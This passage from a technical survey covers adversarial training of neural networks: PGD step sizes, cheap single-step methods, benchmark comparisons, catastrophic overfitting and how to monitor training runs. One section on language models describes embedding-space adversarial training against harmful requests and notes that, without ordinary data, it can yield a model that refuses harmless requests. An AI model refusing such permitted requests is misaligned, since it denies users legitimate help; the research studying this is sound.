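*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) initially found PGD to be a weaker attack than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets, which should not happen if the iterations refine the single step. The cause was the step size. When PGD was run for ten steps at each of five step sizes between 0.005 and 0.10, it became stronger as the step size grew, and it beat FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper recommends $\alpha = \epsilon/K$, but then a pixel whose gradient changes sign even once can no longer reach the edge of the allowed range, so $2\epsilon/K$ or a little more is safer.

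Long steps can also trap PGD in a loop, which Doldo, Everett and colleagues found happens often when the step size is fixed (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, 2025). The loops appeared mostly on inputs where the search finds no error, and they lay on the boundary of the budget, where the projection undoes part of every step. In one CIFAR-10 example, the search alternated between two points, and the sign vectors of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, which means about 15% of the signs flipped at each step.

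A deterministic search that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself forever. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as this happens, or as soon as the model makes an error. This identifies the same images as vulnerable as full-length PGD does, with up to 96% less computation. The shortcut works for measuring robust accuracy, but a search for the worst-case loss should continue past the first error, because the loss can usually still rise.

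The other remedy is to shrink the step size over time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) points out that otherwise the projection can keep PGD bouncing between the edges of the box without reaching the corner. Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, divides the search into exploration and exploitation phases. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains. Whether these changes make the attack stronger is disputed. Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes did worse.

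### Random starts, restarts and what PGD misses

A random start gives the network a different perturbation of the same image in every epoch, which makes it harder for the network to adapt to one particular search path. However, it also makes a very short search less effective. Suppose the loss is linear, so that FGSM from the clean image finds the worst case. From a uniformly random start, one step of length $\epsilon$ followed by clipping takes half of the pixels to the correct edge and leaves the rest, on average, halfway between their clean values and that edge. The search therefore achieves only 75% of the possible increase in loss. With $K\alpha \ge 2\epsilon$, this disadvantage disappears because every pixel can reach the correct edge from any starting point.

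Restarts repeat the whole search from several random points and keep the highest loss, so ten restarts take ten times as much computation. To test how much restarts help, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, yet their losses were close together, without outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

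Exact solvers have since found perturbations that PGD misses. A mixed-integer solver treats the on/off state of each ReLU unit as a binary variable and can find the true optimum in a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* gives an example in which PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the classification of a handwritten 8 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the solver found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a 2. Across a large part of the box of allowed perturbations, the gradient led PGD away from the corner where this one lay, so a few more restarts would probably not have helped.

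*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that PGD is far more likely to miss an error when the nearest adversarial example lies close to the edge of the budget. An input like this is only just vulnerable, so the region that the search has to hit is presumably small. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) compared loss-like objective values instead of errors and found that gradient-based searches sometimes fell well short of the exact optimum, though L-BFGS came closer than PGD. These findings don't contradict the result of Mądry and colleagues, because 100,000 gradient searches that agree with each other could all miss the same worse perturbations.

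### The cost of a step and the number to take

PGD-$K$ needs $K+1$ pairs of forward and backward passes per update, one for each search step and one for the weights. FGSM needs two pairs, so by this count PGD-10 takes 5.5 times as much compute.

The real ratio is usually smaller. The search needs only the gradient with respect to the input, and code that skips the weight gradients during the search saves up to about a third of each step. Part of the work per update also doesn't depend on $K$. *TAET* (2025), a study of adversarial training on image classes of very unequal size, reports 54, 85, 208 and 270 seconds per epoch for 5, 10, 30 and 40 steps. These times are almost exactly $23 + 6.2K$ seconds. Going from ten steps to five saved 36% of the time, whereas counting passes would predict 45%.

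Gowal and colleagues reported that taking more than their usual ten steps did not significantly improve results, and that taking fewer than seven often causes gradient masking unless special care is taken during training. They make both claims in a footnote that gives no figures, and they rely on an earlier paper for the second.

Newer results mostly support the upper limit. In *TAET*, accuracy under attack kept improving beyond ten steps, particularly against FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and peaked at 30. But 30 steps took 2.4 times as long as ten, so the paper recommends ten as a compromise.

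The lower limit holds up less well now, because much research has since gone into the "special care". Several single-step methods now come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone can't explain these results. For plain PGD training, seven to ten steps remains a sensible default.

### Cheaper searches

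*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods for reducing the computation the search requires. Most of these methods use a single step, and much of their design is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

Free adversarial training (Free-AT) computes the gradients for the weights and the input in a single backward pass. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row, and each pass updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step, so the search needs no extra passes. Training can then run for $1/m$ as many epochs. The drawback is that each perturbation step uses a gradient from slightly older weights.

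N-FGSM starts from random noise that can be larger than the budget, takes one sign step and does not project the result back into the budget. The network therefore trains partly on images that the adversary could not produce. The loss on these images can exceed the worst-case loss within the budget, so the logged training loss is no longer a lower bound on that worst case.

A third group of methods spreads the search over several epochs. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes FGSM-PGI, which stores the perturbation of each training image and uses it as the starting point for a single step in the next epoch. Each image gets many steps in total, although the weights change between them. Storing the perturbations takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet (64×64 images in 200 classes), Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for N-FGSM. FGSM-UAP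 avoids most of this extra memory use by storing only a small number of perturbations that each work on many images.

You and Lee's own proposal keeps the search unchanged but replaces the loss in the weight update with a quadratic upper bound on the loss at the perturbation the search finds. This can make a weak search more useful, but the bound does not cover perturbations the search missed.

#### Second-order information

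The one-dimensional example suggests another approach. FGSM fails there because its step is too long, and the curvature of the loss determines the right length. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate it from gradients that training computes anyway. Let $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Along the direction $p$,

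$$\ell(\alpha) \approx \ell(0) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^\top H p.$$

If the curvature $p^\top H p$ is negative, the maximum is at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1 / (p^\top H p)$. Computing $H$ would be far too expensive, but the gradient $g'$ after a step of length $\alpha$ contains the missing term, because $p^\top g' = \|g\|_1 + \alpha\, p^\top H p$. Substituting gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

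In the example, a trial step of 0.2 lowers the gradient from 1 to 0.5. Then $v = 0.5$ and $\alpha^* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which is exactly the maximum. For a linear loss, $v = 1$ and the step can be as long as the cap allows.

The backward pass for the weight update also produces $g'$ if it continues to the input. SORA therefore applies the estimate to the next batch, setting the step size from a running average of $v$. It replaces the numerator with the constant 0.02 and caps the result at $2\epsilon$. Each pixel value then gets its own random step length between 0 and $\alpha^*$. Like N-FGSM, SORA clips to the pixel range but not to the budget.

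On CIFAR-10, the formula gave the maximum step size almost throughout, so the adaptation made little difference. It mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images, where removing it cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. With the adaptive step size, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.86% and 1.90% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues ran the competing methods with settings from earlier papers, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing significantly worse on other datasets. A single-step method that does well on CIFAR-10 therefore still needs testing on any new kind of image.

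#### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do without the search altogether. Their method relies on an identity for the ReLU function, $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2}(z + |z|)$. For a given vector $z$, taking absolute values has the same effect as a reflection, $|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)z$ with a unit vector $v$. A network with $L$ layers then splits into a fixed affine map, which is the same for every input, and an input-dependent part of rank at most $L-1$. The input directions to which this second part responds are

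$$W_1^\top W_2^\top \cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

where $W_\ell$ are the weight matrices and $v_\ell$ the reflection vectors. A forward pass supplies everything needed to compute them. Training penalises the network's response along these few directions, so the inner maximisation disappears.

Johnson and Rim first checked that the directions matter. Removing them from perturbations found by searching for successful attacks on MNIST digits lowered the attack success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Training took the equivalent of 2.8 PGD steps. The models were as robust as those from three-step PGD training for Euclidean perturbations up to 2% of the input's length, and as robust as those from 40-step training up to 1.2%. PGD training was better for larger budgets because the expansion describes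 the network only near the input. The experiments cover only MNIST, so the method is not yet a substitute for PGD at the usual perturbation budgets for images.

### Accuracy and cost in the FastAT benchmark

Published results for fast methods are hard to compare because the networks, training schedules and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented the methods in one codebase. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, three times per method and without extra data. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The table shows some of their results, with accuracies in per cent and AA for accuracy under AutoAttack.

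| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 39.50 | 16.62 | 33 |
| Free-AT | 75.20 | 44.34 | 48.98 | 21.76 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 53.22 | 24.86 | 32 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 | 56.61 | 26.29 | 44 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 50.47 | 26.64 | 43 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 59.11 | 21.44 | 116 |
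| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 57.62 | 26.90 | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with a fraction of the compute. That conclusion depends largely on which PGD result is used for comparison. They say that every method uses weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights, but their table lists PGD both with and without it. PGD with averaging is therefore the fair comparison, and it has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of all the methods tested on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

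LIET, a single-step method that removes label information during training, takes 37% of the time of PGD with averaging and loses only half a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it loses 0.26 points of robust accuracy but more than seven points of clean accuracy. FGSM-PGI loses about one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which makes it the better choice if there is enough memory. Pan also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

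The row for plain FGSM overstates the method's robustness. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the weights with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a model that loses its robustness late in training is scored on an earlier checkpoint. Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class selection of larger photographs.

### Measuring the shortfall

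A benchmark can't tell how good the search is in a particular training run. To measure that, run a much stronger search on a fixed sample of training inputs from time to time, and log how much higher its loss is:

```
probe = 256 fixed training images, without augmentation

every 10 epochs:
    freeze the weights and switch to evaluation mode
    for each (x, y) in probe:
        d        = result of the search used in training
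        L_train  = loss at x + d
        L_strong = highest loss visited, including L_train, in
                   5 searches of 100 steps with shrinking step size,
                   one from d and four from random starts
    log the average of L_strong - L_train
    log the share of images on which only the strong search
        finds an error
```

One check takes 128,000 gradient computations. An epoch of PGD-10 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 550,000, so a check every ten epochs adds about 2% to the computation. Both searches must use the same loss and the same network mode, or the difference between their results will not be due to the search alone. N-FGSM and SORA require projecting $d$ into the budget first.

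Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, give a reason to log the shortfall throughout the run instead of once at the end. They study a version of the problem in which the adversary pays a penalty for distance instead of facing a fixed limit. If the loss is convex in the weights, then after $H$ updates the average of the weights $\bar\theta$ satisfies

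$$F(\bar\theta) - F(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\sqrt{H}} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t,$$

where $F$ is the exact worst-case risk, $\theta^*$ its minimiser, $C$ a constant and $e_t$ the search's shortfall at update $t$. Longer training shrinks the first term but does nothing about the second. An average shortfall of 0.05 thus adds 0.05 to the guarantee, however long the run. Networks are not convex in their weights, so for them this is a guide and not a theorem.

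The logged difference is a lower bound on the true shortfall, since the strong search can also miss the maximum. Adding steps is a weak test. For Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 model, trained using PGD with weight averaging, going from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowered robust accuracy from 55.05% to 54.17%, which looks like convergence, but AutoAttack lowered it to 50.49%. At least one of the strong searches should therefore be a different kind of attack, such as one that maximises another loss, and its errors should be counted in the second log entry. Even AutoAttack can stop too early. Liang and colleagues ran two of its attacks for more iterations than the default on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet-100 images, and on many of them the attacks found the best point only after the default stopping point.

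The check also needs fresh starting points if the training search reuses old ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses an adversarial search in a method for analysing a model's weights, keeps one set of adversarial variables across training batches and improves them with three steps per batch. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch and takes more steps, because the old variables might be stuck in a poor local optimum.

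Recording the step at which each input first fails takes no extra computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared models trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. Their average loss curves looked similar, but many inputs of the 0.1 model failed at various points during the attack, while a large share of the 0.2 model's inputs survived all 20 steps. If many failures in a training run come near the last step, the search is probably too short.

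### Language models

Text consists of tokens, which are whole-number codes for words or parts of words, so there is no small gradient step from one prompt to another. Searching for the worst prompt means trying out discrete replacements, and that is too slow to repeat at every weight update. Many defenders therefore run PGD on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the objective. The training data pair each harmful request $x$ with a harmful reply $y$ and a safe reply $\tilde y$. With $\mathcal{E}(x)$ for the embeddings, the inner search looks for

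$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid \mathcal{E}(x) + \delta\big),$$

and the weight update makes $\tilde y$ more likely relative to $y$ at the perturbed embeddings. A second term trains the model on ordinary requests and answers. This term is essential, since without such data the method can end in a model that refuses harmless requests as well, as *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

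Most points in the embedding budget correspond to no text at all, and many real prompts lie outside it, so the loss this search finds can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss over prompts. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation of why the training still helps. For a simplified linear transformer on regression tasks, they proved a bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and this bound falls as the embedding budget grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Their defence, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the variance of these values. In tests with six language models and six attacks, it gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than the same training without the penalty, but did not eliminate the trade-off.

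Other defenders perturb hidden activations deeper in the network. *Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) tried this at four layers of a vision-language model and found signs that the model adapted to particular patterns in the activations, which may limit the benefit on natural harmful requests. The study measured the loss of usefulness as the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly treats as harmful. It set the weight of the adversarial training where the curves for this share and the attack success rate crossed. This rule is convenient but gives both kinds of error equal importance.

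## When single-step training collapses

A network trained with FGSM can lose almost all its robustness within about a hundred weight updates, often well before training ends. Its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises, so the training log looks normal. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, is the main risk of replacing PGD with a single step. It is separate from the slower decline in robust accuracy late in multi-step training.

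The one-dimensional example in the previous section shows how this collapse happens. FGSM steps over the peak of the loss to a harmless point at $d = 1$, and training on that point does not lower the peak. If a network's loss surface develops this shape around most images, FGSM's perturbations are harmless, and training on them is nearly the same as training on clean images. Clean accuracy then rises, as it would in ordinary training.

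Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had worked nearly as well as PGD, which never found an average loss more than 5% higher.

### The collapse at batch resolution

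Most training logs have one entry per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse happens. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a recent single-author preprint, therefore repeated FGSM training with the same network, dataset and budget and saved the weights every 100 batches. It also saved an exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent values more influence.

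| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means that the training attack perturbs inputs in a direction unrelated to the one that does damage. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. More frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took place over about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

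Over the 200–300 batches before the drop, the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 while accuracy under PGD-10 held up. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have smaller initial margins. In a second training run, images became vulnerable in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48).

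Weak attacks overestimate robustness during the collapse. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as training collapsed. Three such steps cannot reach the edge of the budget from the clean image, and gradient masking makes their directions unreliable. Someone who used a short PGD run to save time would conclude that training was going unusually well.

### How much does the training loss change?

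The preprint's main claim is that the training loss hardly distinguishes robust weights from collapsed ones. To test it, the study took 12 pairs of raw weights $w$ and averaged weights $\bar w$ from around the collapse, moved along the straight line between them,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, with the sharpest change at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6 to 0.8. There is no barrier of high loss between the two solutions. The preprint concludes that training exerts almost no force against the drift, so gradient noise can carry the weights out of the robust region.

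The measurement is informative, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes and keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 even for a perfect model. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.8 is 0.135. That change is small but not negligible, since it is about a sixth of the gap between the minimum of roughly 1.4 and the loss of a uniform guess.

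The starting point also matters. Averaged weights usually have a lower loss than raw ones, so the loss can look flat along a line from $\bar w$ to the collapsed $w$ even if the collapse lowered the loss of the raw weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy double, which suggests that the collapse might lower that loss.

The part about noise fits plain FGSM training least well. In the preprint's own results for that case, the drift has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too, so something is pushing the weights. A flat loss doesn't explain that push, although it can explain why the weights don't return.

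### Rival explanations

#### Local non-linearity

FGSM relies on the input gradient staying nearly constant within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y),\; \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when neighbouring gradients are unrelated. In their run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse.

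They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

Good evidence supports this account's two predictions, that the alignment falls before robustness does and that keeping it high prevents the collapse. But low alignment does not always lead to collapse. Using a simple network, Sivashankar (2021) found in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent collapse but is not necessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the alignment decline gradually without any collapse on ImageNet at budgets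 of 2/255 and 4/255, so a sudden drop is more worrying than a low value.

#### Perturbations that lower the loss

*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) studies abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed training inputs with a lower loss than the clean originals, like the point $d = 1$ above. The number of these examples is closely linked to the collapse. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop in which training on a few such examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them.

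If abnormal examples start the collapse, their share of the batch should rise before other signs appear. Teymourian and colleagues compared the timing in an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the alignment did. This order suggests that abnormal examples amplify a distortion already under way, although the evidence comes from one run.

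Teymourian and colleagues examined the shape of the distortion by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed model trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255, and it also rose and fell with the length of a step in the opposite direction. The model had fitted the region around the attack's usual end point but was still vulnerable in a gap before it. The researchers call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to large, fixed-length steps with too little variety.

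Fixed-length perturbations alone do not cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training with every final perturbation moved to a corner of the box, so that each pixel changed by exactly 8/255, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and zero for FGSM. The outcome depended on whether the search found a corner with a high loss.

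#### A hidden trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that FGSM perturbations come to work like a weak backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in some training images so that the model later responds to it instead of the content. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, and the network can learn to use it.

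If this is right, perturbations for the same class should share a pattern, and suppressing that pattern should prevent collapse. Zhao and colleagues added a term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, FGSM with random starts finished with 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of zero, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255.

Their other measurements fit the shortcut explanation less well. In the collapsed model, the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class-specific part must be small. Perturbations within a class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a strong shared trigger would make them more alike. The network's predictions within a class were more uniform under FGSM training, which is at least compatible with a shortcut.

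The studies also disagree about where in the network the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found a few weights far larger than the rest in collapsed models and suspect that these form the shortcut. In the weight-drift preprint, restoring the most-changed fifth of the weights, measured by their share of the total change, to healthy values raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, against 40.9% before the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise describes a broad change, in which the model almost completely loses features that several classes share.

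Judging by the timing, local non-linearity probably comes first, abnormal examples make it worse, and a fairly flat training loss prevents recovery. A remedy's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because penalties derived from quite different theories all prevent collapse in some settings.

### Remedies and their limits

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs. The first four rows are from Pan and Yao's benchmark, and the last is from the weight-drift preprint, which used the same protocol.

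| Remedy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 94 |
| Wider noise (N-FGSM) | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 32 |
| N-FGSM with abnormal-example penalty | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 | 31 |
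| Output penalties with weight resets | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 63 |

#### Random starts

Starting FGSM from a random point allows training with larger perturbation budgets, but training still collapses when the budget is large enough. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. The large spread in the table also suggests that training occasionally fails.

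The benefit comes mainly from smaller perturbations. For a step of length $\alpha$ from a uniform random start, followed by clipping, the average squared size of the perturbation over $d$ pixel values is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ and a budget of 8/255, this corresponds to about 7/255 per pixel value. With early stopping in all cases, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% with a full step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) cites a different explanation, that random starts let the network recover from a collapse.

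Shortening the step is therefore the easiest fix to try, but the network then never trains on the outer part of the perturbation budget.

#### Gradient-alignment penalties

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. In their experiments, it prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But Zhao and colleagues report that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255, ending with zero accuracy under PGD-10. The two studies used different training schedules, and the result may also depend on the strength of the penalty.

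GradAlign's other limit is training time. Its penalty contains a gradient, so the weight update has to differentiate a second time, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD-10 training with weight averaging and was also less robust, so there was no reason to use the single-step method there.

#### Wider noise and varied steps

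N-FGSM is as fast as plain FGSM and far more stable than ordinary random starts, which makes it a good first choice for CIFAR-sized images. On PathMNIST, where N-FGSM did far worse than SORA, the abnormal-example penalty also failed, with 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviation of the penalty's results exceeds their mean, which shows that some runs collapsed there too.

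#### Resetting the weights to their average

The weight-drift preprint measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value so far, the method replaces the weights with their moving average and continues training. This threshold lies between the drops observed over 600 epochs of healthy training, which never exceeded 6.5 points, and those in the first bad epoch of each collapse, which were all at least 9.6 points.

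The timing of the reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With the same training up to that point, a threshold of ten delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch just before the collapse also rescued this run, so the benefit came from returning to the average.

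The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker than the table suggests. Most of the method's accuracy comes from the training loss, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images and needs three forward passes per update. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the reset never fired. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it, but it fired in only one of the four runs where it was enabled. The other seed that had collapsed finished normally without a reset, probably because small changes to the code alter the random numbers. The preprint notes that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

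Resets do not fix plain FGSM training, whose averaged weights also drift. The best result with resets was 38.34%, about the same as choosing a good early checkpoint. In the benchmark's CIFAR-100 runs that collapsed and could be reconstructed, the averaged weights also collapsed, 1 to 29 epochs after the raw weights.

#### Penalties on the weights

In an ablation with three runs per method, Zhao and colleagues found that weight decay, a plain penalty on the squared norm of the weights, did not prevent collapse. The model lost its robustness in the later stages of training. The linear case suggests that stronger weight decay might help, since large weights make a model sensitive to its input, but clipping large weights also helped only partly and could fail at any time.

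Their own penalty remained stable. It is negligible until a weight differs from its layer's average absolute weight by about ten times that average, and then grows exponentially. FGSM with random starts and this penalty finished with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255.

The difference is probably because ResNet-18 normalises the output of each convolution. Halving all the weights of such a layer leaves the normalised output unchanged, so a squared-norm penalty can shrink the weights without removing the outliers. The ablation doesn't rule out that another penalty strength would work, but the weight-drift runs also collapsed with ordinary weight decay of 0.0005.

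Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair models that had already collapsed. One epoch of training on clean images brought the network out of the collapsed state, and adversarial training could then continue. They warn that this fix is temporary because the collapse tends to return.

### Monitoring a run

The cosine between the two input gradients that SORA already uses, one from the search and one at the perturbed image, gives an early warning of collapse and takes almost no extra computation to log. Teymourian and colleagues call it PertAlign. In their run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD diverged.

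The following schedule combines this signal with direct measurements, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and batches of 128:

```
every batch:
    log PertAlign, averaged over the last 20 batches
    log the share of images whose loss fell during the search

every 100 batches, and at once if PertAlign drops below
70% of its average over the previous 1,000 batches:
    run PGD-10 (step size 2/255) on 256 fixed held-out images
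    save weights and optimiser state; keep the last ten copies

every epoch:
    run PGD-10 on 1,000 other held-out images
    log clean accuracy on the same images

ALARM if PGD-10 accuracy is more than
    10 points below its best on the 256 images, or
     8 points below its best on the 1,000 images
```

The two PGD checks together add about 20% to the computation of FGSM training, and the total is still less than a quarter of the computation for PGD-10 training. The eight-point threshold comes from the weight-drift preprint. The 70% and ten-point thresholds are only starting values, and all three need adjusting on a healthy run if the dataset or method changes. A drop in PertAlign alone is a reason to run a PGD check immediately, but not to reset.

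When the alarm fires:

1. Stop the run and repeat the measurement on the 1,000 images.
2. If the drop is real, go back to a saved copy from before PertAlign began to fall, usually at least 300 batches earlier.
3. Change the search before continuing, since the same settings are likely to fail again. Shorten the step or switch to N-FGSM.
4. If the alarm fires a second time, finish the run with PGD-10. Two-step PGD is not a safe substitute, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it collapse at larger budgets.

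If the averaged weights pass the PGD-10 check, resetting to them can replace the second step. Networks with batch normalisation need their running statistics recomputed first, or the averaged model will score no better than chance.

Training loss, FGSM accuracy and three-step PGD are all unsuitable for detecting collapse. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is also unreliable at the epoch level, where the weight-drift preprint found gaps of 15 points in runs that did not collapse.

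Even PGD-10 on held-out images can miss a collapse. In one of the preprint's runs, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% to the end and the attack directions remained aligned, yet test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. The only visible sign was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with about 80% in runs of the same method that did not collapse. An unexpected jump in clean accuracy justifies running AutoAttack on images that were not used to choose the weights.

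## Bounding the worst case from above

While a search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, certified training computes an upper bound and updates the weights to lower it. If the calculation shows that the margin over every wrong class stays positive, it also proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the model's answer is correct throughout the perturbation budget. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

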